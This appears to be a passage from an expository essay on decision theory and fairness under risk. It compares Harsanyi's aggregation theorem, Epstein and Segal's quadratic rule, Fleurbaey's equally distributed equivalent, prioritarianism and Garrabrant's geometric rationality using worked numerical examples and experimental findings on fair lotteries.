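Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, rejected the idea that lotteries promote fairness. On his view, if it is equally good for Ana or Ben to get the place, tossing a coin for it improves nothing. Epstein and Segal say only that they do not accept this. The disagreement is hard to settle by argument because Harsanyi judges only results, while Broome also gives some weight to how people are treated in reaching them.

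Harsanyi's position has the awkward implication that an expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between Ana and Ben is also indifferent between a fair draw and one that gives Ana a 99% chance. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that a rigged draw usually causes resentment or invites corruption, but that answer does not apply to the case where nobody will ever learn how the computer decided.

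His second objection is that even if randomisation were valuable, it has already happened. People's genes and circumstances come from accidents of birth and life history, and Harsanyi asked why an official draw should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Broome raised similar doubts in *Uncertainty and Fairness*, another paper from 1984, using examples in which accidents in people's lives had already provided the randomisation.

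Harsanyi gives the example of a policy that randomly reallocates genes among people who already have them. Most of us would not think this better than keeping the natural allocation, but it might seem that anyone who values fair lotteries should welcome it.

Epstein and Segal reply that, under their axiom, randomising between two options is desirable only if society still ranks them equally. Before birth, society may have no view about who should get which genes, so a random allocation is desirable, and nature provides one. After birth, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, just as the winner of a coin toss has a better claim than the loser, so there is no reason to randomise again.

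Epstein and Segal then turn the argument against utilitarianism. Suppose surgeons could transplant organs without risk or cost. When someone's organ fails, society could let that person bear the loss, or it could pick someone at random and force the two to exchange organs. A utilitarian would be indifferent, because one person ends up with the failed organ either way, but their ex ante fair society strictly prefers to leave the organs where they are. Sen had made the same point in 1977, observing that utilitarians would not mind the reallocation of genes that Harsanyi used against their critics.

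This reply shows that valuing fair chances need not lead to endless randomising, but it leaves open when a draw is needed. Suppose the army must conscript one of two people who differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. If the law says that green-eyed people serve, nature has in a sense already held the draw. Epstein and Segal answer that a society that chose this rule before the two were born, and stuck to it, would not be indifferent about whom to conscript. If it is indifferent, they say, it should hold a draw. Their model assumes the indifference and does not specify the moment from which to count people's chances.

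A theory of claims can fill some of that gap. Eye colour gives nobody a stronger claim to avoid the army, so people's claims are still equal after birth and a lottery is appropriate. In the organ case, healthy people presumably have a right to their own organs, which gives them the stronger claim.

Natural lotteries may also be less fair than they look. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a natural one that people suspect of bias. In the conscription example, eye colour may be random at birth, but if blue-eyed legislators choose the rule, they already know that it spares them.

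### Do people choose fair lotteries?

Experiments can show whether many people share Diamond's preference. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied games in which people accept or reject proposals. In one, both players gain if they agree, but each prefers a different agreement. Adding an unbiased lottery to the possible proposals affected acceptances and rejections much as adding an even division did. In a second game, people more readily accepted the same unequal outcome when an unbiased draw had selected it than when a biased draw had. So people respond to how an outcome was selected as well as to the outcome itself.

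In *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?*, Schmidt and Trautmann (2019) put 876 participants in Heidelberg and Frankfurt into groups of three. One member of each group, the allocator, gave €8 to one of the other two and €2 to the other, knowing only how they had answered five political questions. The recipients could then pay a small amount to increase or reduce the allocator's earnings.

In 28 groups in the basic version, one recipient was politically closer to the allocator, and that person got the €8 in 25 of them. In another version, allocators set each recipient's probability of getting the €8, and the recipients never learned the probabilities. The most common choice was 50–50. An expected utility maximiser with even a slight preference for the politically closer recipient would have given that person the €8 for certain.

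The 50–50 choices are still weak evidence of a strict preference for fair chances, because an indifferent expected utility maximiser could also make them. Willingness to pay for a fair draw would be stronger evidence. When allocators could publicly let a 50–50 device decide, most did so if it was free, and a substantial share did so even when they had to pay. But the recipients could see this, so some allocators may have been paying to avoid blame. A better test would be to charge people for a fair draw that nobody else knew about.

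Another version suggests that allocators care a great deal about being seen to be fair. They could avoid looking at the recipients' political answers. Only 12.5% did so when the recipients would not know, compared with 52.3% when they would.

Other experiments also find a preference for randomising. Fudenberg and Levine cite Krawczyk and Le Lec's work on giving other people chances as evidence that people care about ex ante fairness. Schmidt and Trautmann cite several studies that found random allocation to be an important method for people making decisions like that of the mother in Machina's example. One of these, a 2018 study by Miao and Zhong, takes up the example itself.

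If people accept losing a fair draw more readily than losing to someone's decision, even an agent that sees no value in fair chances has a practical reason to draw lots. These findings are weaker evidence that an agent should value fair chances in themselves. People also make the Allais choices, which defenders of independence regard as mistakes. And people's behaviour doesn't always match what they think is right. The allocators in Schmidt and Trautmann's basic version overwhelmingly favoured those who shared their politics, yet rated the fairness of their own procedure at only 2.45 out of 7. Allocators in a version where chance decided rated that procedure at 4.03.

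## What kinds of inequality aversion can an expected utility maximiser have?

An expected utility maximiser can prefer equal results to unequal ones, but it can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. If it dislikes inequality more than the people it acts for dislike risk, it also cannot always follow their preferences between lotteries, even when they all agree. This follows from a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

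### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Suppose several people rank the same lotteries, and so does an agent acting for them. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms.
2. The agent's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. This is ex ante Pareto indifference.

Let U₁ to Uₙ be the people's expected utilities and W the agent's. Then there are fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery X,

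W(X) = a₁U₁(X) + … + aₙUₙ(X) + b.

The proof has four steps:

1. If two lotteries give people the same list of expected utilities, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the agent. W therefore depends only on the list, and we can write W(X) = f(x), where x is the list for X.
2. Expected utilities are averages, so the mixture pX + (1 − p)Y has the list px + (1 − p)y. The possible lists thus form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its members.
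3. The agent's utility is an average as well, so f(px + (1 − p)y) = pf(x) + (1 − p)f(y). A function with this property is called affine.
4. On a convex set of lists, every affine function is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant.

Step 3 excludes the square-root rule applied to expected utilities, because that rule is strictly concave rather than affine.

Condition 3 alone allows zero or negative weights. To guarantee positive weights, we need the strict version of ex ante Pareto, which requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

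*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a more concrete proof, and one of its steps shows where it rules out concern for equality. Suppose one coin toss leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0), and another leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1). Ana and Ben each have an even chance of 1 in both tosses, so the agent must be indifferent between them. If its utility for (0, 0) is zero, it follows that u(1, 1) = u(1, 0) + u(0, 1). An agent that reduced its utility for (1, 0) and (0, 1) because they are unequal would violate this equation.

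*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves that, for a finite population, the agent still ranks lotteries by expected total utility even without completeness and continuity, although each "utility" may then be an array of numbers.

The theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a policy gives one person 20 and the other −10 in one of two states, and the reverse in the other state. Each person thinks the state that favours them has probability 0.6, so each expects 8 and prefers the policy to getting 0 for certain. Their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs, so it gives the agent little reason to choose the policy. The examples below all use a coin that everyone agrees is fair.

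Some writers have applied the theorem to AI. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that an agent combining several objectives must keep the same weights whatever the state or policy, so if Ben fell behind, it could not give his interests more weight. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, concludes that designers of a friendly AI should probably not add an equality term to its utility function, because the intuition behind the term is less trustworthy than the axioms. But the theorem excludes an equality term only if the agent must also respect ex ante Pareto.

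### Utility, wellbeing and the dispute with Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen replied that it was "primarily a representation theorem", because its utilities come from people's rankings of lotteries and need not measure wellbeing. John Weymark added that the sum is conventional, since the cubes of those utilities would represent the same rankings, but the formula would no longer be a plain sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer both by starting with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total wellbeing. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that people's wellbeing must then itself work as their expected utility, so any agent that meets the conditions maximises a weighted sum of wellbeing. Greaves,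 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is about words. In her view, "wellbeing" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one.

The dispute matters here because, if utility can differ from wellbeing, an expected utility maximiser can have one kind of inequality aversion. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. An agent that adds up utilities then scores wellbeing levels of (5, 5) at 4.47 and (10, 0) at 3.16, so it prefers the equal distribution while meeting all of Harsanyi's conditions. But it must be exactly as averse to inequality as these people are to risk, because the same square root determines both. Each person is, for example, indifferent between a wellbeing level of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put it,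 the theorem links the correct attitude to risk with the correct attitude to inequality. If people should be neutral about risks to their wellbeing, the agent has to be a utilitarian.

An agent that dislikes inequality more than people dislike risk must give up ex ante Pareto. The numbers below are levels of wellbeing, and a prospect is better for a person when it gives them higher expected wellbeing.

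### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes an agent that uses the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome. This is the level of wellbeing that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson developed the idea around 1970. For n people and a concave function φ, a standard formula is

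e(u₁, …, uₙ) = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n).

If φ is the square root, we average the square roots and then square the result. For (100, 0), the average is (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so the equivalent, e, is 25. The agent is indifferent between this outcome and one where Ana and Ben have 25 each. It ranks lotteries by the expected value of e, so it is an expected utility maximiser. Ex post prioritarianism instead uses the expected sum of the square roots, without converting the sum back to an equivalent.

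| Option | Expected equivalent | Expected sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) for certain | 25 | 10 |
| Coin toss: (100, 0) or (0, 100) | 25 | 10 |
| Coin toss: (100, 100) or (0, 0) | 50 | 10 |
| (50, 50) for certain | 50 | 14.14 |

Neither agent gains anything by tossing a coin to decide who gets the 100. But Fleurbaey's agent cares whether Ana and Ben win and lose together. It assigns a score of 50 to a toss that gives both of them 100 or both of them 0, and a score of 25 to a toss that gives 100 to one and 0 to the other. This violates ex ante Pareto indifference, because Ana and Ben each have an even chance of 100 or 0 in both tosses and are therefore indifferent between them.

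The prioritarian agent is indifferent between the two tosses because it adds up people's results separately. However, it violates the strict version of ex ante Pareto even when there is only one person. Suppose Ana can have 100 for certain or an even chance of 64 or 142. The gamble is better for her, because its expectation is 103. But the agent refuses it on her behalf, because the square root of 100 is 10 and the average of √64 and √142 is about 9.96. Concern for equality cannot justify the refusal, since nobody else is involved. Fleurbaey's agent accepts the gamble, because for one person the equivalent is that person's wellbeing.

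Toby Ord used a two-person case to argue that this is a serious problem for prioritarians. One option is a coin toss that gives both people 4 or both people 100. The other gives one person 36 and the other 49 for certain. The gamble has the higher expectation for each person, 52, and is sure to produce equality. An agent that maximises the expected sum of square roots still rejects it, by 12 to 13. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, replies that prioritarians can avoid this result without giving up expected utility theory. The theory requires them to average some utility function over outcomes, but that function need not be the sum of square roots. Any increasing function of that sum ranks outcomes in the same way when there is no risk. Converting the sum into the equally distributed equivalent removes the extra aversion to risk and keeps the aversion to inequality,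 so the agent prefers the gamble, by 52 to 42.25.

### Why Fleurbaey's agent cannot avoid every conflict

Fleurbaey derives his rule from three requirements, all weaker than Harsanyi's. The agent must respect state-by-state dominance. It must prefer one certain outcome to another when everyone is better off in the first. And it must rank lotteries by people's expected wellbeing when no state contains any inequality. Now take any lottery and replace each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. The agent considers each replacement as good as the original, so by dominance the new lottery is as good as the old one. Everyone bears the same risk in the new lottery, so the agent must rank it by expected wellbeing, which is the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent.

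The trouble starts when only some people take a risk. Suppose the agent must choose among three policies:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | (200, 200) | (200, 200) |
| Solo | (401, 200) | (1, 200) |
| Shared | (299, 299) | (99, 99) |

Ana expects 201 under Solo and 200 under Safe, and Ben gets 200 either way, so it seems the agent should prefer Solo to Safe. It should also prefer Safe to Shared, under which both people expect only 199. By transitivity, it should prefer Solo to Shared. But an agent with even a moderate dislike of inequality prefers Shared's (299, 299) to Solo's (401, 200) if the coin lands heads, and Shared's (99, 99) to Solo's (1, 200) if the coin lands tails. Dominance therefore requires the agent to rank Shared at least as high as Solo, which contradicts its preference for Solo over Shared.

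This argument, adapted from Fleurbaey's, does not use independence, so it also applies to agents whose theory weakens independence but keeps dominance. Fleurbaey also proves a general version. If an agent respects dominance and lets any group take a risk that its members share and that affects no one else, it must prefer any option with a higher weighted sum of expected wellbeing.

Fleurbaey's own agent avoids this by refusing to let Ana take her gamble. With square roots, it scores Safe at 200 and Solo at about 175. But its choice also depends on Ben's wellbeing, which the gamble doesn't affect. If Ben had 0 instead of 200, Safe would score 50 and Solo 50.25, so the agent would approve the gamble. Fleurbaey acknowledges that this is awkward. The dead are unaffected too, so the agent would need to know how well past generations lived before it could assess risks to people alive today. It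 could leave the dead out, but then its evaluations would change as people died.

### Expected utility, ex ante Pareto or inequality aversion

Given that people care about their expected wellbeing, Harsanyi's theorem leaves a three-way choice.

| | Keep | Give up |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, Broome | Expected utility and ex ante Pareto | Aversion to inequality in people's utilities |
| Fleurbaey, Adler | Expected utility and aversion to unequal results | Ex ante Pareto |
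| Diamond, Epstein and Segal | Ex ante Pareto and aversion to unequal prospects | Expected utility for the agent |

Broome's place in the first row needs a qualification, because he adds up utilities as Harsanyi does but lets unfairness lower the utility of the person who suffers it. Fleurbaey finds this attractive but says it leaves open exactly how to include a dislike of inequality.

Fleurbaey defends the second row by arguing that unanimity before a coin toss can depend on ignorance. Ana and Ben are indifferent between (2, 2) for certain and a toss that leads to (4, 0) or (0, 4), because neither knows who will lose. If they knew how the coin would land, one of them would object to the toss. The agent already knows that somebody will end up with 0, so it can side with that person without knowing who it is. I find this persuasive for cases where one person's gain is another's loss, but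 it doesn't support blocking Solo, where the agent knows no more than Ana does about how her gamble will turn out and Ben has nothing at stake.

The third row has a problem of its own. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will benefit either high or low latitudes, harm the other, and leave the world much worse off either way. Suppose two regions would have (2, 2) without the change and (5, 0) or (0, 5) with it, each with probability ½. An agent that applies the square-root rule to expectations prefers the change, because each region now expects 2.5. Yet it considers either result worse than no change. Diamond could answer that society also cares about fair procedures, but nobody in this example has set up a procedure. The chances are equal only because nobody knows what the climate will do.

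An agent can rarely hold the second and third positions together. In *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) study two families of rules for an observer who imagines having some chance of being each person. One family transforms each person's expected utility before adding, and the other uses expected equivalents, as Fleurbaey does. With at least three people and mild conditions on their preferences, only utilitarian rules belong to both families.

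### Ex post fairness and attitudes to one's own risks

An agent with its own stake in the outcome faces a further conflict, which Fudenberg and Levine prove in the second half of their paper. They call an agent ex post fair if, for at least one pair of coin tosses, it prefers that it and the other person do well or badly together rather than have opposite fortunes. They show that no agent with transitive preferences can be ex post fair and also meet two other conditions:

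- *Correlation invariance:* if the agent prefers one lottery over its own income to another, it still does when the other person's results on heads and tails are swapped.
- *State independence:* it makes no difference to the agent which side of the coin leads to which outcome.

Write the agent's income first. Together gives (0, 0) on heads and (1, 1) on tails, while Apart gives (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. The proof is short:

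1. Suppose the agent is ex post fair and prefers Together to Apart.
2. Swap the other person's results in both lotteries. Together becomes (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails, and Apart becomes (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. By correlation invariance, the agent still prefers the first of these lotteries.
3. The first is now Apart with heads and tails exchanged, and the second is Together with heads and tails exchanged. By state independence, the agent prefers Apart to Together, which contradicts step 1.

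This proof doesn't use the independence axiom, so the conflict remains even for agents that reject expected utility theory. An ex post fair agent that doesn't care which side of the coin produces which outcome has no fixed preferences over gambles with its own money, because its choice among them depends on how its outcomes correlate with other people's.

An agent can still care about both kinds of fairness. Fudenberg and Levine average two extensions of the Fehr–Schmidt formula to lotteries, one using expected utilities and the other using expected incomes. If the expected-utility part has a small enough positive weight, the agent is fair both ex ante and ex post. But the agent also violates independence and correlation invariance, which fits Fleurbaey's complaint that such mixtures have the drawbacks of both criteria they combine.

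### Choosing before or after the coin lands

In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson studied how the timing of a social choice can affect its result. An example from Mongin and Pivato illustrates the effect:

| | Heads | Tails | Each person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 |
| Narrow | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 |

Suppose a society uses the square-root rule. If it chooses before the coin lands and applies the rule to people's expectations, it picks Wide, by 13.42 to 13.34. If it waits until the coin has landed, it picks Narrow, by 13 to 12, whichever side comes up. Waiting therefore gives both people a worse prospect than Wide would have given them.

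A utilitarian picks Wide at either time, because the total is 90 under Wide and 89 under Narrow. Myerson proved that a rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities if its choice never depends on timing and it always picks an efficient option, meaning one that no alternative beats for everyone.

Fleurbaey's agent scores Narrow at 42.25 and Wide at 36, so it picks Narrow whether it chooses before or after the coin lands, which avoids the timing effect. But if it chooses before, Ana and Ben would both ask it to pick Wide.

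## What preferences over lotteries does an ex ante fair agent have instead?

An agent that gives up independence can still rank all lotteries in one consistent order and respect people's unanimous preferences. Epstein and Segal prove that, with one more axiom, its welfare function must be quadratic in people's expected utilities. Several other functions produce Diamond's preference for the coin toss, but they differ in how much a fair draw is worth and when it should be even.

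### A weaker axiom than independence

Epstein and Segal assume that each person follows expected utility theory and that the agent's own ranking is complete and transitive. They then place four axioms on the agent:

- *Strong Pareto:* the strict version of ex ante Pareto, together with Pareto indifference.
- *Continuity:* if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does after a small enough change in the probabilities.
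- *Mixture symmetry:* if the agent ranks X and Y equally, it also ranks pX + (1 − p)Y and (1 − p)X + pY equally, for every p.
- *Randomisation preference:* if the agent ranks X and Y equally but people disagree about which is better, it strictly prefers ½X + ½Y to either.

Mixture symmetry replaces independence. If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, mixture symmetry requires it to rank a mixture of them the same when their probabilities are swapped. In Diamond's case, a draw that gives Ana a ⅔ chance must be as good as one that gives Ben a ⅔ chance. Independence is stronger because it requires every mixture of X and Y to be as good as X, whereas mixture symmetry also lets the agent rank the mixtures above X.

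That seems obvious when the two options are mirror images, but Epstein and Segal want the axiom to hold for any two options the agent ranks equally. They argue that an agent who ranks two options equally has judged that the competing claims balance. An agent who then cared which option was more likely would contradict this judgement.

The square-root rule, which adds up the square roots of people's expected utilities, violates mixture symmetry. It scores both (16, 0) and (4, 4) at 4. If (16, 0) has a ¾ chance and (4, 4) a ¼ chance, Ana expects 13 and Ben expects 1, which scores 4.61. With the chances reversed, they expect 7 and 3, which scores only 4.38. Epstein and Segal would see a bias towards Ana. A defender of the rule could reply that lifting Ben off zero matters most, and that a ¼ chance of 4 already achieves much of that while taking little from Ana. This reply seems reasonable, and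 it makes mixture symmetry less compelling when one option is much more unequal than the other.

Epstein and Segal reject a similar axiom for three options. Under this axiom, if an agent ranks X, Y and Z equally, swapping the probabilities of X and Y in any lottery over the three leaves its value unchanged. Suppose Z is the same as Y. A lottery with ½ on X and ½ on Z is then an even toss between X and Y. Swapping the probabilities of X and Y gives ½ on Y and ½ on Z, which is Y for certain. The toss would therefore be worth no more than Y, contrary to randomisation preference. Epstein and Segal argue that the third option breaks the symmetry between the other two.

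### The quadratic theorem

The theorem states that the four axioms hold if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by a function of the form

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ

that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave over the available prospects. Here uᵢ is person i's expected utility, and the constants aᵢⱼ and bᵢ are left for the designer's ethical views to settle.

We can easily check that a quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry. For any two lists of expected utilities x and y,

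W(px + (1 − p)y) − W((1 − p)x + py) = (2p − 1)(W(x) − W(y)).

If the agent ranks x and y equally, the right-hand side is zero, so it ranks the two mixtures equally too. The converse is harder, and Epstein and Segal take it from earlier work with Chew Soo Hong on individual choice. Roughly, as we move in a straight line from x to an equally good y, welfare must rise to a peak at the midpoint and then fall symmetrically, as a parabola does. Only quadratic functions, and functions that give the same ranking as a quadratic one, do this for every such pair.

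The simplest version treats everyone alike. It needs a common scale with a meaningful zero and no negative utilities:

W = λ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢuⱼ, with λ at least 0 and less than 1.

For two people this is λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂. If λ were 1, it would be (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks lotteries by total expected utility, so the agent would be a utilitarian. Smaller values of λ mean more aversion to inequality.

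Epstein and Segal show that this function is a positive multiple of

μ² − K × variance, where K = (1 − λ)/(n + λ − 1).

Here μ is the mean of people's expected utilities, and the variance measures how far those expected utilities lie from the mean, not how risky the lottery is. With two people and λ = ½, K is ⅓ and the multiple is 3. Giving Ana the place has a mean of ½ and a variance of ¼, so it scores 3 × (¼ − 1/12) = 0.5. The coin toss has the same mean and zero variance, so it scores 3 × ¼ = 0.75.

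This agent's preferences depend on where we set the zero of utility. With λ still at ½, it assigns 16.5 to (4, 1) and 17.28 to (2.4, 2.4), so it prefers the equal option even though the total is slightly lower. If we add 10 to everyone's utility, the options become (14, 11) and (12.4, 12.4), and the agent prefers the unequal one, by 466.5 to 461.28. Multiplying all the original utilities by 10 would not change its preference.

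The agent's choice can also depend on how much an unaffected person has. Suppose a third person, Cleo, gets the same amount whichever option the agent chooses. If Cleo gets 0, the scores are again 16.5 and 17.28. If Cleo gets 10, they are 166.5 and 163.28, so the agent switches to the unequal option.

### Adding up people's prospects

Ex ante prioritarianism avoids this dependence on Cleo. It ranks lotteries by

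g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is increasing and strictly concave, so a gain in expected utility counts for more the worse a person's prospect is. The square-root rule is one example. Cleo adds the same amount to both scores, so her position cancels out. Philosophers call this separability between people.

A separable sum usually violates mixture symmetry, as (16, 0) and (4, 4) showed. Some choices of g satisfy both conditions. For instance, g(u) = 2u − u² makes the sum quadratic as well as separable. But this g stops rising at u = 1, so the designer has to fix a ceiling on utility in advance, and that ceiling determines how averse to inequality the agent is.

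Generalised utilitarianism lets the function differ from person to person. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, derive it from a thought experiment of Harsanyi's. An impartial observer ranks policies without knowing who she will be. Let zᵢ be her probability of becoming person i. She ranks policies by

z₁φ₁(u₁) + … + zₙφₙ(uₙ),

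where each φᵢ is an increasing function.

The observer faces two kinds of chance. Her imaginary lottery over identities is an accident of birth, and the real lotteries people face are life chances. If she is equally likely to be Ana or Ben, she has a ½ chance of getting the place whether the organisers toss a coin or hand it to Ana. Harsanyi's observer therefore doesn't care which they do. An observer who prefers life chances to accidents of birth wants them to toss the coin. Grant and colleagues prove that, if people's interests conflict, an observer has this preference exactly when every φᵢ is weakly concave. If she is indifferent between the two kinds of chance, she is a utilitarian.

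This approach only partly gives up independence. Each person satisfies it for real lotteries, and the observer satisfies it for imaginary ones, but she need not satisfy it for the real lotteries that other people face. If her functions are strictly concave, her ranking of policies violates independence in Diamond's case.

Using a different function for each person allows for different attitudes to risk. Suppose the observer thinks Ana and Ben would be equally well off with the place and equally badly off without it, but that Ana is more comfortable with risk. We could take the square root of Ana's expected utility and leave Ben's unchanged. A half chance then counts as about 0.71 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. The observer still prefers a fair toss to giving either of them the place outright, but she most prefers a draw that gives Ana a ¼ chance and Ben a ¾ chance. Most of the probability can go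 to Ben because even a ¼ chance counts as 0.5 for Ana.

### The geometric average and Nash bargaining

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a theory he calls geometric rationality. The agent works out each person's expected utility, u₁ to uₙ, and then takes the geometric average of these values. With equal weights, this is the nth root of the product u₁ × … × uₙ.

The idea is closely related to John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties choose the option with the largest product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. The geometric average is a root of the product, and taking a root doesn't change which product is largest. It therefore selects the same option as Nash's solution if each person's utility is set to zero at what they would get if the talks failed.

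Multiplying has the advantage that the agent doesn't need to compare people's units. If we measure Ben's utility on a scale ten times as fine, every option's product becomes ten times as large, so the ranking stays the same. The other rules need a common unit. The geometric average does still need a zero point for each person.

Garrabrant illustrates the theory with a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta, and the husband has a stronger preference for Boston. They also have an 80% chance of a job offer that would take them to California, which the husband would love. The numbers below are one possible set that fits this example.

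| | Wife | Husband | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| California | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

Without the possible offer, the couple would choose Boston. With it, they plan to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come. The husband already expects a great deal from California, so it seems fair to let the wife have her way in the remaining 20% of cases. This violates independence, because mixing both cities with the same chance of California reverses their ranking. Garrabrant's defence against the charge that someone could exploit such a couple depends on their sticking to the plan.

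For positive utilities, the geometric average is a form of ex ante prioritarianism, because its logarithm is the average of log uᵢ. For two people with equal weights, it also ranks lotteries the same way as the quadratic rule with λ = 0, because that rule reduces to 2u₁u₂.

### How much is a fair draw worth?

The table below compares the rules on Diamond's case. Let p be Ana's chance of the place and 1 − p Ben's. Scores are comparable only within a row. If Ana and Ben each had the chance shown in the last column, the agent would consider that as good as giving Ana the place.

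| Rule | p = 1 | p = ⅔ | p = ½ | Equal chances as good as p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: u₁ + u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% each |
| Quadratic, λ = ½ | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.75 | 41% each |
| Ex ante prioritarian: √u₁ + √u₂ | 1 | 1.394 | 1.414 | 25% each |
| Generalised utilitarian: ½√u₁ + ½u₂ | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.604 | 38% each |
| Geometric: √(u₁u₂) | 0 | 0.471 | 0.5 | 0% each |

Every agent except the utilitarian prefers a ⅔ chance for Ana to certainty, and an even chance to a ⅔ chance. But they differ widely in how much they value fairness. To get a fair draw, the quadratic agent would accept up to an 18% risk of wasting the place, and the square-root agent up to 50%. The geometric agent would accept any risk short of certainty, because giving Ana the place outright leaves Ben with no chance and makes the product zero.

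For the same reason, the geometric agent is indifferent between giving Ana the place and leaving it empty, which violates strong Pareto. A designer could avoid this by giving the loser a utility slightly above zero. If losing counts as 0.1 and winning as 1.1, the agent accepts a risk of up to about 54%. But then how much the agent values fairness depends on a number the designer chose mainly to avoid a zero.

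### Weighing prospects and results together

All the rules so far depend only on people's expected utilities, so they rank these two coin tosses equally: one that gives a place to only one of two people, and one that gives a place to both or neither. Each person has an even chance of a place in both cases.

*Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) describes an early attempt to capture the difference between ex ante and ex post inequality. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a weighted combination of a Gini measure applied to people's expected incomes and the expected value of the same measure applied to their actual incomes. Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin extended the idea to a wider class of functions in 2004.

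The rank-weighted rule from earlier, which counts the better-off person's utility once and the worse-off person's twice, shows how such a combination works.

| Option | Score from prospects | Average score from results | Equal weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ana the place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss: one gets a place | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Toss: both get a place or neither does | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

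An agent that looks only at prospects is indifferent between the last two options, and one that looks only at results is indifferent between the first two. The mixed agent ranks all three separately. It prefers sharing the place, which scores 1.5 for both prospects and results, to tossing for it. This preference fits Broome's view that equal results are fairer than equal chances.

Not everyone will prefer the toss in which people win or lose together. Hayashi and Lombardi ask us to suppose that the lottery is a natural disaster. Somebody is sure to survive if people's fortunes are opposed, but there is an even chance that the whole society dies if they are shared. Someone who cares about this "social safety" could reasonably prefer the toss in which fortunes are opposed.

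Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gives axioms for a mixed model of an agent with its own stake in the outcome. His example is a football fan who finds a single Super Bowl ticket and has to decide whether to use it secretly or toss a coin with his brother. The agent ranks lotteries by

V = δU(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × expected value of U(actual payoffs),

where U is the Fehr–Schmidt formula, with α for dislike of being behind and β for dislike of being ahead. The weight δ runs from 0 to 1. Fudenberg and Levine used the same average to show that an agent can care about both kinds of fairness, and Saito's theorem identifies the preferences that lead to it.

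Two of his five axioms place most of the constraints on how the agent ranks lotteries. His dominance axiom requires the agent to rank one lottery at least as high as another if it does at least as well on both equality of prospects and equality of results. Constant independence keeps the ordinary independence axiom only for mixtures with an outcome that gives everyone the same amount, on the grounds that such a mixture can't change who is ahead. The quadratic agent violates even this weaker axiom. With λ = ½ it prefers (2.4, 2.4) to (4, 1), but if we mix each evenly with (10, 10), it prefers the mixture containing (4, 1), by 116.6 to 115.3.

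For the brother with the ticket, a fair toss needs a surprisingly large δ. Take α = 1 and β = 0.6, values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 30% of the population, and let the ticket be worth 1:

1. Keeping the ticket is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and giving it away is worth 0 − 1 = −1.
2. The toss gives both brothers an expected payoff of ½, so its score from prospects is 0.5. Its average score from results is (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3.
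3. The toss is therefore worth 0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ) = 0.8δ − 0.3, which is at least 0.4 only if δ is 0.875 or more.

An impartial planner using the rank-weighted rule would prefer the toss for any positive δ, because it loses nothing when Ben wins. But the brother gives up half his chance of the ticket and also risks feeling envy.

Some people make choices like this. Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people could keep €1, donate it to the Red Cross or let a 50-50 draw decide. A quarter chose the draw.

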